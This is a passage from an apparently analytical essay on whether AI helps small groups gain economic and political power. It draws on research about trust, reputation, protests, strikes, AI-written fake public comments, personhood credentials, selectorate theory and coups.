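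In the contest with the canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. Participants could lose only the bonus, which the researchers had just given them. About four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

People need much more confidence to risk a large sum. Suppose a saver can lend £10,000 to a new company and earn £500 in interest, but will lose everything if its founders are dishonest. If p is the chance that they are honest, she gains on average only if

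p × 500 > (1 − p) × 10,000

so p must exceed about 95%. A brilliant conversation might raise her estimate from 60% to 75%. She would then think much better of the founders but still be unwise to lend them anything.

The same reasoning applies to a company that shares its trade secrets with a supplier, or a party that chooses a treasurer. Both need to know how somebody will behave once cheating becomes profitable, and an honest person and a clever cheat can both argue well. None of the three sets of experiments asked people to take a risk like this. The experiments also paired strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage may not extend to competition with people the audience already knows and trusts.

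AI will probably help swindlers find more of the people who send their savings to strangers after a persuasive conversation. But a swindler can make a living from a few victims in every hundred thousand people, and needs each victim's trust only once. A bank, a hospital supplier or a government needs a large share of the people it deals with to keep trusting it for years.

### Collateral, records and personal ties

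Collateral is something valuable that a borrower loses if she doesn't repay. If the company's founders leave £10,000 with a third party as security, honest founders get it back and lose perhaps £400 in interest, while dishonest ones lose the whole £10,000. AI doesn't narrow this difference, because it depends on what the founders do later, not on how well they write. But founders without £10,000 can't show their honesty this way, so they lack trust because they lack capital.

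A track record takes years to build and is hard to fake because it has to come from other people. AI can quickly write a hundred fake customer testimonials for a website, but a freelancer's reputation score on Freelancer.com depends on jobs that real employers posted and rated. A group could still fake such a record by hiring itself, though it would have to pay for the jobs and get past the platform's checks.

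Personal ties are harder to measure, but studies of lobbying provide unusually good evidence. Lobbyists who used to work for politicians say that clients pay for their expertise, while critics say it is for access. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) separated the two by examining what happened when a lobbyist's former employer left the United States Congress. The lobbyist lost a personal connection in office but still knew as much about legislation as before.

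One study used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare lobbyists who lost a connection to a politician they had worked for with lobbyists whose connections stayed the same. When a senator left office, the revenue of a lobbyist who had worked for that senator immediately fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, and didn't recover. The drop was large if the senator had served on the committees for finance or spending, but there was no clear effect if the politician had served on none of the most powerful committees.

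AI can draft briefing papers, but it can't provide the connections a lobbyist makes during five years in a senator's office. But a lobbyist kept about three quarters of her revenue after the senator left. Some of that revenue probably came from other contacts, which the study didn't track, and some from expertise that AI may now supply. A small group with AI could therefore compete for part of a lobbyist's business without having any contacts.

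Money can also help people get access to officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members. All the members had donated to campaigns, but the organization randomly chose which offices to tell. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors.

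The requests were otherwise alike, so better writing couldn't explain the difference. Anyone can claim to be a donor, but American campaigns must publish the names of their larger donors, so an office can check the claim. The experiment measured meetings, not votes or changes in policy, and an official may listen to a donor and then ignore her. Even so, an outside group that can't get a meeting has little chance to use its arguments, however good they are.

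### Established names and newcomers

Easily produced content seems to have made a good reputation more valuable on Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert report that, among the applications employers considered, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth a price cut of $28 before ChatGPT and $46 by 2024. Cui and colleagues warn that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no track record.

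Reputation was a poor substitute for the information employers had lost. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and everything else visible about a worker, apart from the proposal and price, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Established workers can therefore gain even if they are no better than newcomers. A capable newcomer used to be able to prove herself with two minutes of careful writing, but AI has largely taken away that option.

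Newcomers also face more competition from one another. Workers with no previous hires sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards, while the average number of applicants per job rose from 29 to 63. If overwhelmed employers read only the top of the list, which the platform orders mainly by reputation and past performance, they will never see many newcomers' applications.

Publishers may respond to AI-generated writing by refusing all submissions. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 after receiving many AI-generated stories. Unknown authors depend on open submissions, while a well-known author can still write to an editor she has met. The paper also cites accusations that *Sports Illustrated* published articles written by AI, which suggests that established names can also damage the trust they have built.

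Some evidence favours newcomers. Cui and colleagues found that access to the writing tool raised a worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, although this result was fragile. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a field experiment in which older writing assistance, without generative AI, raised jobseekers' hires and wages with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Persuasive AI could also help a small charity that can't afford professional canvassers compete with a famous one.

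These findings are consistent if AI helps newcomers when people judge the content itself but hurts them when people use the content to judge its author. But small coding jobs are a narrow test. Someone choosing a bank or a newspaper has more at stake than someone spending $100 on a website, and may rely even more on a familiar name.

### AI could make checking cheap too

The best reason to expect newcomers to recover is that AI can also test applicants. An employer with 60 applicants for a $100 job can't afford to test them all if each test takes $30 of somebody's time. If an AI examiner costs 50 cents per test, testing everyone costs $30. The employer could then ignore both the letters and the reputation scores, and a talented newcomer would have as good a chance as anyone.

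Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. A voter or investor could use a similar tool to check a persuasive stranger's claims. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research in which applicants could choose between an AI and a human evaluator. Strong and weak applicants chose differently, so the choice helped to reveal their ability.

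But applicants can use AI during a test too. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants has held all its session-based exams in test centres since March 2026, according to *AI and the Market for Signals*. Test centres make cheating harder, but rooms and invigilators cost money, so checking doesn't always get cheaper. After the programming website Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers, the remaining answers were longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part.

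Vaccari also shows that more checking can leave an employer knowing less. In the model, a company that sells AI assistance can respond to longer supervised trials by switching from helping strong applicants stand out to helping weak ones blend in. This is a theoretical result about a single AI supplier, and Vaccari finds that employers can recognize ability again when suppliers of the same technology compete.

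Checking works best for ability, because a programmer can show that she can program, while nobody can test now whether a party's treasurer will steal in six years. AI could still reduce how much the party needs to trust her by examining the accounts every day and blocking unusual payments. A lender could also limit its risk by giving a new company a small loan and increasing it as the company builds a track record. Monitoring is much less useful for protecting secrets, because a company that discovers a leak can end the relationship but can't make a competitor forget what it has learned.

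## Studies of votes, strikes and protests: power that depends on numbers

Headcount power comes from the number of people who vote, strike, march or refuse to cooperate. A party with honest officers and excellent leaflets still loses if too few people vote for it. Each person adds only a little of this power, with one vote, one job to leave and one body to put in front of a police line. AI can find such people, persuade them and tell them where to meet, but it can't vote, strike or march in their place.

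Suppose 20 people want to unseat a mayor who won her last election by 2,000 votes. With AI, they can hold a separate conversation with every voter in the city, which would once have taken hundreds of canvassers. They still need 1,001 of the mayor's voters to switch to her opponent, and they have only 20 votes of their own. AI is already good at getting people to do small things, such as signing a petition, but joining a strike means losing a day's pay, and joining a march may lead to arrest.

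### How many people a movement needs

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. Chenoweth and Stephan think this explains much of the difference in success rates. A larger campaign can shut down more of the economy, and its members are more likely to know soldiers who might refuse to shoot at them.

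Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population was actively taking part. Activists now call this the 3.5% rule. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. Organizers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025 claimed nearly 7 million participants, or about 2% of the population.

In 2020 Chenoweth published some cautions about the 3.5% rule. Bahrain's 2011 uprising failed after neighbouring states sent forces to help the government, although over 6% of the population took part at its peak. A 1962 revolt in Brunei also failed despite passing the threshold. Most successful nonviolent campaigns, however, never reached 3.5%. The figure comes from attempts to bring down governments or win independence, so it's a poor guide to campaigns with smaller aims, such as lower bus fares.

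It is also hard to tell how much a campaign's size contributed to its success. People are more willing to join a protest when the government already looks likely to fall, so a huge crowd may partly result from the government's weakness. The data also include only campaigns that attracted at least 1,000 people. They leave out small groups that nobody joined, which are the cases we could learn most from about how hard it is to start a movement.

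### What politicians notice about a protest

Most protests don't threaten to remove anyone from power, and they work, if at all, by changing what politicians think. Wouters and Walgrave tested this in *Demonstrating Power* (2017) with 269 Belgian politicians, including ministers and party leaders. Each politician watched two invented television reports, about a minute long, on a march for a fairer asylum procedure. The researchers varied the size of the march, whether the marchers agreed on their demands, whether they behaved peacefully, and whether they planned to come back.

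When the report described over 5,000 marchers instead of about 500, politicians' agreement with the marchers rose by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their intention to act rose by 0.44. Describing the marchers as united rather than divided raised both by 0.35. By these estimates, 500 people with one clear demand would influence politicians about as much as 5,000 who disagreed with one another. This is mildly encouraging for small groups, because AI can help organizers find a demand that everyone accepts.

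But these effects are small compared with those of politicians' existing views. The model predicts an agreement score of 8.6 for a French-speaking left-wing specialist who fully supported asylum seekers, and 2.4 for her opposite. That gap is about 22 times the effect of a crowd ten times larger. The study also measured politicians' intentions just after they watched a video. Leuschner (2024) notes that most research on particular features of protest offers little insight into politicians' immediate reactions.

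On 15 April 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, compared places where it rained that day with places where it didn't. Fewer people came to the rallies where it rained, and Republicans received fewer votes there in the following year's elections. One day's weather is unlikely to have affected those elections in any other way, so the size of the rallies probably affected the vote.

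### When crowds become easier to gather

In Wouters and Walgrave's videos, the reporter also said that the larger march had drawn more people than expected and the smaller one fewer, so politicians may have been reacting partly to surprise. If AI makes crowds easy to gather, politicians may come to expect large ones.

Zeynep Tufekci made a related argument about social media in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent about six months arranging buses, food and a sound system for some 250,000 people. Anyone who saw the crowd could infer that the same organization might also register voters or run a boycott. Protesters can now fill a square within days, so a crowd of the same size is weaker evidence of what they could do next. (This is the same problem that AI causes for costly signals such as cover letters.)

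Tufekci also thinks the slow work of organizing made movements stronger, because people learned to make decisions together as they did it. The protesters who occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013 gathered quickly but had no agreed way to choose negotiators or change tactics.

Chenoweth's later figures fit this argument. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that movements became more common in the 2010s but only about a third of them succeeded, a lower rate than in earlier decades. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Chenoweth partly blames a reliance on street demonstrations and digital organizing. But governments had also become better at dividing and watching their opponents, and these data can't separate the two causes.

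AI could supply some of what Gezi's protesters lacked. It can keep membership lists, book buses and summarize what thousands of supporters want, which a group of 20 couldn't do by hand. It's less clear that members would accept a negotiator because an AI system had recommended her.

### Strikes depend on employers needing the workers

A strike puts direct pressure on an employer by stopping work. Suppose a warehouse brings in $1 million a day and has 500 workers who earn $200 a day each. If a strike closes it, the company loses $1 million in revenue and saves $100,000 in wages, so it is $900,000 a day worse off. If machines can keep 80% of the business going, the company is only $100,000 a day worse off, and at 90% the strike costs it nothing.

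When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept much of the schedule running. Nurses have been harder to replace. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) found that deaths among patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State were about 18% higher than usual, and that hospitals with replacement nurses did no better than those without.

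AI is making some workers easier to replace, but unevenly. A client whose remote freelancers refused to work could get much more done without them than a year ago, given how far agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen. But if the two baristas at Andon's Stockholm café walked out, Mona would have to close it. Some workers have used their bargaining power while they still had it. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that limited how studios could use AI in writing scripts.

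If machines take over most of a workplace, only a few people may still be able to shut it down by striking. If only ten technicians can restart a warehouse's robots, they could close it as effectively as its 500 workers once could. But the company could afford to pay ten people extremely well, and would have a strong reason to train others to do their job. The other workers would lose the power to close the warehouse, and so would any outside group that hoped to organize them.

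A vote is different because it counts whether or not anyone needs the voter's work.

### Letters from people who don't exist

A group that can't recruit enough people may be tempted to invent supporters. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. One organized campaign generated more than 8 million of them, and a college student on the other side used a script to send about 7 million. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38% of them.

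AI removes this clue by writing every letter differently. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner report that legislators answered the AI's emails only 2 percentage points less often than the students'. On gun control and health, the response rates were almost identical.

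The experiment measured replies, but a polite reply takes a legislator's office little effort and doesn't show that anyone changed a vote. Some legislators also noticed mistakes, such as a "single father" named Rebecca, and others represented so few people that an unfamiliar name looked suspicious. Current models would seldom make the kind of mistake GPT-3 made. They can also mention the right bridge or school, so local details are now weak evidence that a letter is genuine.

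Kreps and Kriner advised officials to give less weight to the volume of mail, and some officials already did. *Lost in the Flood* (2019) examined more than 1,000 campaigns in which organizations sent the US Environmental Protection Agency identical or nearly identical comments. The agency acknowledged the campaigns to a limited degree, but they didn't affect the substance of its rules. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure on government agencies, notes that form letters seem to matter less than sophisticated comments.

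These findings come from form letters, however. An official who ignores 10,000 copies of one letter might still be impressed by 10,000 different ones.

Other officials are becoming suspicious of anything that reads like AI. McCabe, a legislator, writes that he will keep answering his constituents but won't treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine correspondence. One sign he looks for is writing that doesn't match the sender's education or background. This is only one legislator's policy, but it could lead him to discount letters from honest constituents who write poorly and ask AI for help.

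### The campaign against Southern California's air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. According to Canary Media, the rules would have encouraged manufacturers to raise the electric share of their sales to 30% by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

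Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. It usually gets only a handful of comments on an item. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, took credit for the campaign but didn't answer questions about who had paid for it.

The district's staff contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

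Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, has a headline that goes beyond the evidence. Nobody outside the campaign knows exactly what the AI did, and the district never established that AI had written the emails. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were fake. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and they probably weren't, since people are more likely to answer if somebody has misused their name. If CiviClick reached over half a million people, as it says, 20,000 real messages would have required only about 4% of them to send one.

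The board was also under pressure from a federal prosecutor, who had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. That seems likely, but two members would have had to change sides for the rules to pass, and we can't tell whether they would have without the emails.

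A later, similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area involved far fewer messages. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters to the regional air district, which was considering rules to phase out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business association, had paid the company. The district's staff recommended a year's delay. One resident later said the letter sent in their name was forged.

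Neither campaign was run by a few outsiders using a chatbot. The Council's members include Chevron and the utility PG&E, and Chevron gave it about $150,000 in the quarter when the Council campaigned against the rules, though the Council wouldn't say what the money was for. But a small group could probably afford a campaign of 85 letters.

### Checking that people are real

California's legislature responded with a law, passed in final votes of 74 to 0 and 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the "members of the public" for the purposes of open meetings, records requests and rulemaking. It also prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as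 they don't send an unusual number.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would create barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The law also has a serious enforcement problem. It lets agencies use detection tools that an earlier act requires AI developers to provide, but most public comments are text, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes that act as requiring tools that recognize AI-generated images, audio and video.

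An agency can instead check with the senders, as South Coast did, but it then has to decide how to count people who don't reply. If South Coast had counted only confirmed emails, two out of 175 would imply about 230 genuine messages out of 20,000. That is close to the roughly 250 people who joined the board's meeting, but it would exclude every real opponent who ignored an unexpected email from a government office.

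California checks ballot petitions more strictly. A proposed statute needed 546,651 valid signatures to qualify for the 2026 ballot. County officials compare a random sample of signatures with their voter records, so inventing voters is of little use. Campaigns usually have to hire people to collect signatures, which costs millions of dollars, so a group needs money to prove that it has enough supporters.

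Signature checks can also exclude real people. Washington State's auditor found that in the 2020 general election, officials rejected Black voters' mail ballots over signature problems about four times as often as white voters'. Officials accepted the great majority of ballots from every group, and the auditor found no evidence of bias in their decisions, but a check can burden some people more than others without anyone intending it.

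*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes credentials meant to allow such checks without revealing who somebody is. A person proves to an issuer once, perhaps by showing a passport, that she is human and doesn't already have a credential. The issuer gives her a digital key. When she comments on an agency's rule, her phone uses the key to prove that she holds a valid credential, without giving her name. The agency gets the same pseudonym each time, so she can't pose as a hundred people. Another website gets a different pseudonym, so the two can't combine their records about her.

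These credentials don't show that a person lives in the district or wrote the comment herself, and she could rent hers out. If people charged $5, a campaign could get 20,000 comments for $100,000, which is a lot for three students but not for an oil company. Whoever issues the credentials can also decide who counts as a person. An issuer that requires a passport excludes people without one. Biometric checks have met resistance too. World, which scans people's irises, had to stop collecting data in several countries, and in 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete what it had collected there.

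Even mild checks may put people off commenting. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, worries that people won't comment if they fear a data leak, and suggests asking only for a postcode. But a campaign with a database of residents' names and addresses can easily supply residents' postcodes.

Agencies could also stop treating comments as votes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that they use AI to group comments by issue. Officials would answer each distinct argument once, and treat the number of duplicates as a sign of public interest but not as additional evidence. Ten thousand invented homeowners with the same complaint about costs would add little. A small group with one good argument would benefit, while a large group of real people with a simple objection would lose some influence.

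### Where counterfeit numbers work

Faking support costs more when people have to show up in person, but it is still possible. In 2018 New Orleans learned that a contractor had paid people $60 each to attend public meetings in support of a gas power plant proposed by the utility Entergy. At that price, 20,000 supporters would cost $1.2 million. The city council fined Entergy $5 million but let its approval of the plant stand.

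Crowd counts can be contentious too. After the Million Man March in Washington in 1995, the National Park Service estimated 400,000 participants, and the organizers, who claimed far more, threatened to sue. The service stopped publishing crowd estimates. AI can now count heads in aerial photographs cheaply, but it can also produce a convincing photograph of a crowd that never gathered, so someone independent has to take the photographs.

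Faked public support therefore works best in emails, online petitions and written comments, where officials usually hear from very few people and don't check their identities. It is also more useful for delaying or blocking a decision than for carrying one out. The Bay Area letters may have helped to postpone a rule, but putting residents' names on letters doesn't win a campaign their votes or get them to strike.

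Once officials know that some public comments are fake, they may discount all of them. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, warns that every AI comment makes the others less credible. An oil company can still send a lobbyist, so the people who lose most are those who really did write in and had no influence except their numbers.

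## Historical data on coups and enforcement: who makes decisions hold

A city council can vote for a tax, but somebody has to collect it from people who refuse to pay. Few groups have much enforcement capacity of their own, and most rely on the state's without noticing.

### How an unpaid invoice gets paid

Suppose three programmers in England deliver a £50,000 system and the customer won't pay. AI can write the reminder, the legal claim and the reply to the customer's excuses. If the programmers win and the customer still doesn't pay, the court can order the customer's bank to hand over the money. It can also register a charge against the customer's building, or authorize enforcement officers to seize goods. If someone blocks the door, the officers can call the police.

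A billionaire with the same unpaid invoice would need the same officers. She could afford better lawyers, but if she hired twenty men to carry off the customer's servers without a court's permission, the police would arrest them. Likewise, an owner's residual control rights, which Hart describes, are worth something because a registry lists the owner and the police will remove a trespasser.

This helps small groups, since three programmers with a valid court judgment can use the same procedures as a multinational. In a country with working courts, enforcement is a minor obstacle for an ordinary business, though it can be slow and the customer may have no money.

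A business loses this advantage if the courts become unreliable. In allAfrica's *Military Coups Promise Change* (2026), the economist and legal scholar John Mukum Mbaku explains that coups unsettle the legal system, so investors can't be sure that anyone will enforce a long-term contract. He cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that a coup can reduce economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year. Unreliable courts probably account for only part of that reduction, because coups also bring sanctions and violence.

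### Private substitutes for courts

Companies often agree to let a private arbitrator settle their disputes. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, and AI may make it very cheap. But an arbitrator can't force the loser to pay, so a winner who isn't paid must ask a court to enforce the award. More than 170 countries have signed a 1958 convention that obliges their courts to enforce foreign awards, with a few exceptions.

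Online marketplaces can punish a seller who cheats by banning her, without going to court. A seller who expects to earn $24,000 from future sales has little reason to cheat for $5,000, but she might for $50,000. The ban doesn't return the buyer's money unless the marketplace still holds it. It also fails if the seller can come back under another name, so marketplaces check identities, usually with government-issued documents.

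A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that transfers digital assets when certain conditions are met. If both sides deposit their money in advance, neither can refuse to pay. However, the program controls only what is inside the system, so it can transfer a token that represents a flat but can't evict the tenant.

People can also overrule the program. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, to take roughly $50 million in digital currency. The code had allowed the transfers, but most of Ethereum's users, thousands of people, agreed to adopt a new version of the ledger that reversed them, and the fund's investors got their money back.

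Protection rackets can enforce agreements about physical goods without the state's help. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta analyses the mafia as an industry that sells protection to people who don't trust each other or the government. A cattle breeder told Gambetta that he and the butcher each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a third man a share of the price to guarantee the sale.

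Gambetta also explains why a private protector is a poor replacement for a court. The protector earns more if people distrust one another, so he has a reason to keep them suspicious. His customers can't appeal if he sides with someone who pays him more. He also needs a reputation for violence and people willing to carry out his threats, and AI doesn't supply either by doing intellectual work. A new group entering this business would have to deal with the existing protectors as well as the police.

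### How few supporters a ruler can manage with

The state's enforcers need a reason to obey. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed selectorate theory, which starts from the idea that every ruler depends on some minimum number of supporters. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

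*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of the groups that choose rulers or keep them in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for the next king was 197 barons and the pope. Saddam Hussein let every adult in Iraq vote, but he needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own clan. In the Soviet Union, almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so a disloyal official was easy to replace.

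The size of a ruler's coalition affects how she spends public money. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000, who can either spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country or divide it among her supporters. Ten supporters would prefer the money, because each would get $100, but 100 supporters would get only $10 each and would prefer the public good. With 50 supporters, the two choices are worth the same to each of them.

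Their model also implies how much a ruler must pay to prevent supporters from joining a rival. In a simplified version, where supporters care only about money and the ruler provides nothing else, the total she must pay each year is

m = R(1 − d) / (1 − dW/S)

where R is the money available each year, W is the number of supporters she needs, and S is the size of the selectorate. The last term, d, is the value supporters put on a dollar next year compared with a dollar today.

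Suppose R is $100 million, d is 0.9, and the ruler needs ten supporters out of a selectorate of 10,000. A rival could offer the ten all $100 million from his first year, or $10 million each. But after that he would choose his permanent supporters from all 10,000, so each defector would have a one in a thousand chance of staying on the payroll. The ruler can match this offer by paying each supporter about $1 million a year.

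| Supporters needed | Size of selectorate | Total cost per year | Pay per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | $18.2 million | $3,600 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | $11.0 million | $11,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | $10.1 million | $101,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | $10.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 10 | 20 | $18.2 million | $1.8 million |

As the coalition shrinks from 5,000 to ten, each supporter's pay rises about 275-fold, but the ruler's total cost falls by 45%, and she can keep the difference. A ruler who could manage with fewer people would therefore have a strong incentive to do so.

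In the last row of the table, only 20 people are capable of doing the work. A rival would probably need the same people, so they risk less by defecting, and the ruler must pay them nearly twice as much. The ten technicians who could shut down an automated warehouse would be in a similar position. How easily the ruler could replace her remaining supporters matters as well as how few she needs.

The theory gives every supporter equal weight, although a tank commander is usually more useful to a ruler than a postmaster. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether anyone can identify the selectorate and the winning coalition in authoritarian countries where formal rules for choosing a leader don't exist or don't matter. It also criticizes how the theory's developers measured the two groups. The table is therefore useful for reasoning about incentives, but it can't predict what a particular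 general will demand for his support.

### What the coup datasets count

Some supporters try to remove a leader themselves, without waiting for a rival to make an offer. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, combined 14 earlier lists of coups and checked the events against news reports and historical accounts. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Attempts became rarer after the 1960s, but 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded.

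Since 2020, soldiers have seized power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon, and twice in Burkina Faso, according to allAfrica's *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix* (2026). The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition of a coup, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026.

The success rate of coups depends on which failures researchers count. *Coup agency and prospects for democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares several datasets for 1950 to 2017. In one, 40% of 530 attempts succeeded, and in another, 51% of 409 did. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

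The success rate of about half may overstate a small group's odds, because it comes from people who already held positions in the state and thought they had a good chance. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes attempts by anyone outside the state, so they removed rebel offensives, popular protests and invasions by foreign armies or mercenaries from the earlier lists. We therefore can't use their data to calculate how often outsiders succeed.

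*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 and finds that civilians led only a small number. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he couldn't get enough support from the military. He had an office, a staff and a national reputation, far more than a group of twenty people with AI would have.

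Outsiders have occasionally seized power. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew the president of the Comoros, a small island state, with about 50 men. When he returned and took power again in 1995, French troops removed him after about a week. A few dozen people can sometimes overthrow the government of a very weak state, but a stronger state may then intervene against them.

### Why officers watch one another

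Most coups involve little fighting. To explain why some succeed, Singh argues in *Seizing power* that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do whatever he expects the other officers to do. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

Suppose a colonel mildly prefers the government to the plotters but is terrified of ending up on the losing side. His battalion is too small to decide the outcome. If he thinks the plotters have a 70% chance of winning, his safest choice is to join them. If every colonel reasons like this, the plotters win even though most officers preferred the government. The same colonels would have defended the government if each had expected the others to.

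In Singh's account, plotters win by making success look inevitable, and generals do this best because other officers believe them. Attempts from lower ranks fail much more often. Albrecht and colleagues classify plotters by political position instead of rank and find a similar pattern. Officers outside the political elite led 286 of the 477 attempts in their data, but attempts by members of that elite were much more likely to succeed.

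The statistics don't prove that expectations determine whether coups succeed. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, points out that the book's quantitative case relies on only two correlations, with the plotters' rank and with the outcomes of earlier coups. Generals may win simply because they command more troops. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that Turkish plotters failed in 2016 despite taking over the state broadcaster, and that loyal officers ended a Ghanaian attempt in 1967 by arresting the leaders.

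The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh's argument. The highest-ranking officers supported it, so the plotters should have had overwhelming force, but it collapsed within three days because other officers doubted that it would succeed.

An outside group is at a disadvantage whether troops or expectations decide the outcome. It has no troops, and officers have no reason to expect their colleagues to follow twenty strangers. Even the political outsiders in Albrecht and colleagues' data were military officers.

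AI may not make up for this, even though it is persuasive and expectations depend on information. A colonel needs to know what the other colonels will do, not hear a good argument for the new government. If anyone can fabricate a general's announcement, he has more reason to rely on people he knows personally. Nobody has tested whether officers would react this way, and confusion could also lead them to make mistakes.

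### When soldiers and police refuse orders

Enforcers can also stop a ruler by refusing to act. In Belgrade in October 2000, most of the police let a huge crowd take over the parliament building, and President Slobodan Milošević conceded defeat the next day.

The sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared three armies in *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013). Egypt's army wouldn't save President Mubarak, Bahrain's stayed loyal to the monarchy, and Syria's split. Nepstad emphasizes whether soldiers benefit from the regime, whether they expect it to survive, and whether religious or ethnic divisions separate them from the protesters. Bahrain's Sunni rulers had recruited Sunni soldiers, some of them foreign, and most of the protesters were Shia. Three cases are too few to show how much each factor matters.

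Refusing is also a coordination problem, because a soldier who refuses alone can expect punishment. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison. His refusal changed little because others were willing to take his place, and his army went in without him.

Recent events in Niger show how military rulers can lose the obedience of their own soldiers. In *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes how a garrison mutinied in 2025 over poor living conditions and shortages, then detained the senior officers who came to negotiate. On 29 August 2026, soldiers who reportedly included junior officers and frontline troops fought in the capital against forces loyal to the junta. The government regained control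 within hours. Russia said its troops had helped, according to *All of Africa Today* (allAfrica, 2026).

Historical cases probably understate how much refusal matters. A president who expects the police to disobey may never order them to shoot, so historians will have no refusal to record. But famous refusals may make us overestimate how often soldiers disobey, because routine obedience is written about less.

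### Automated force and who owns it

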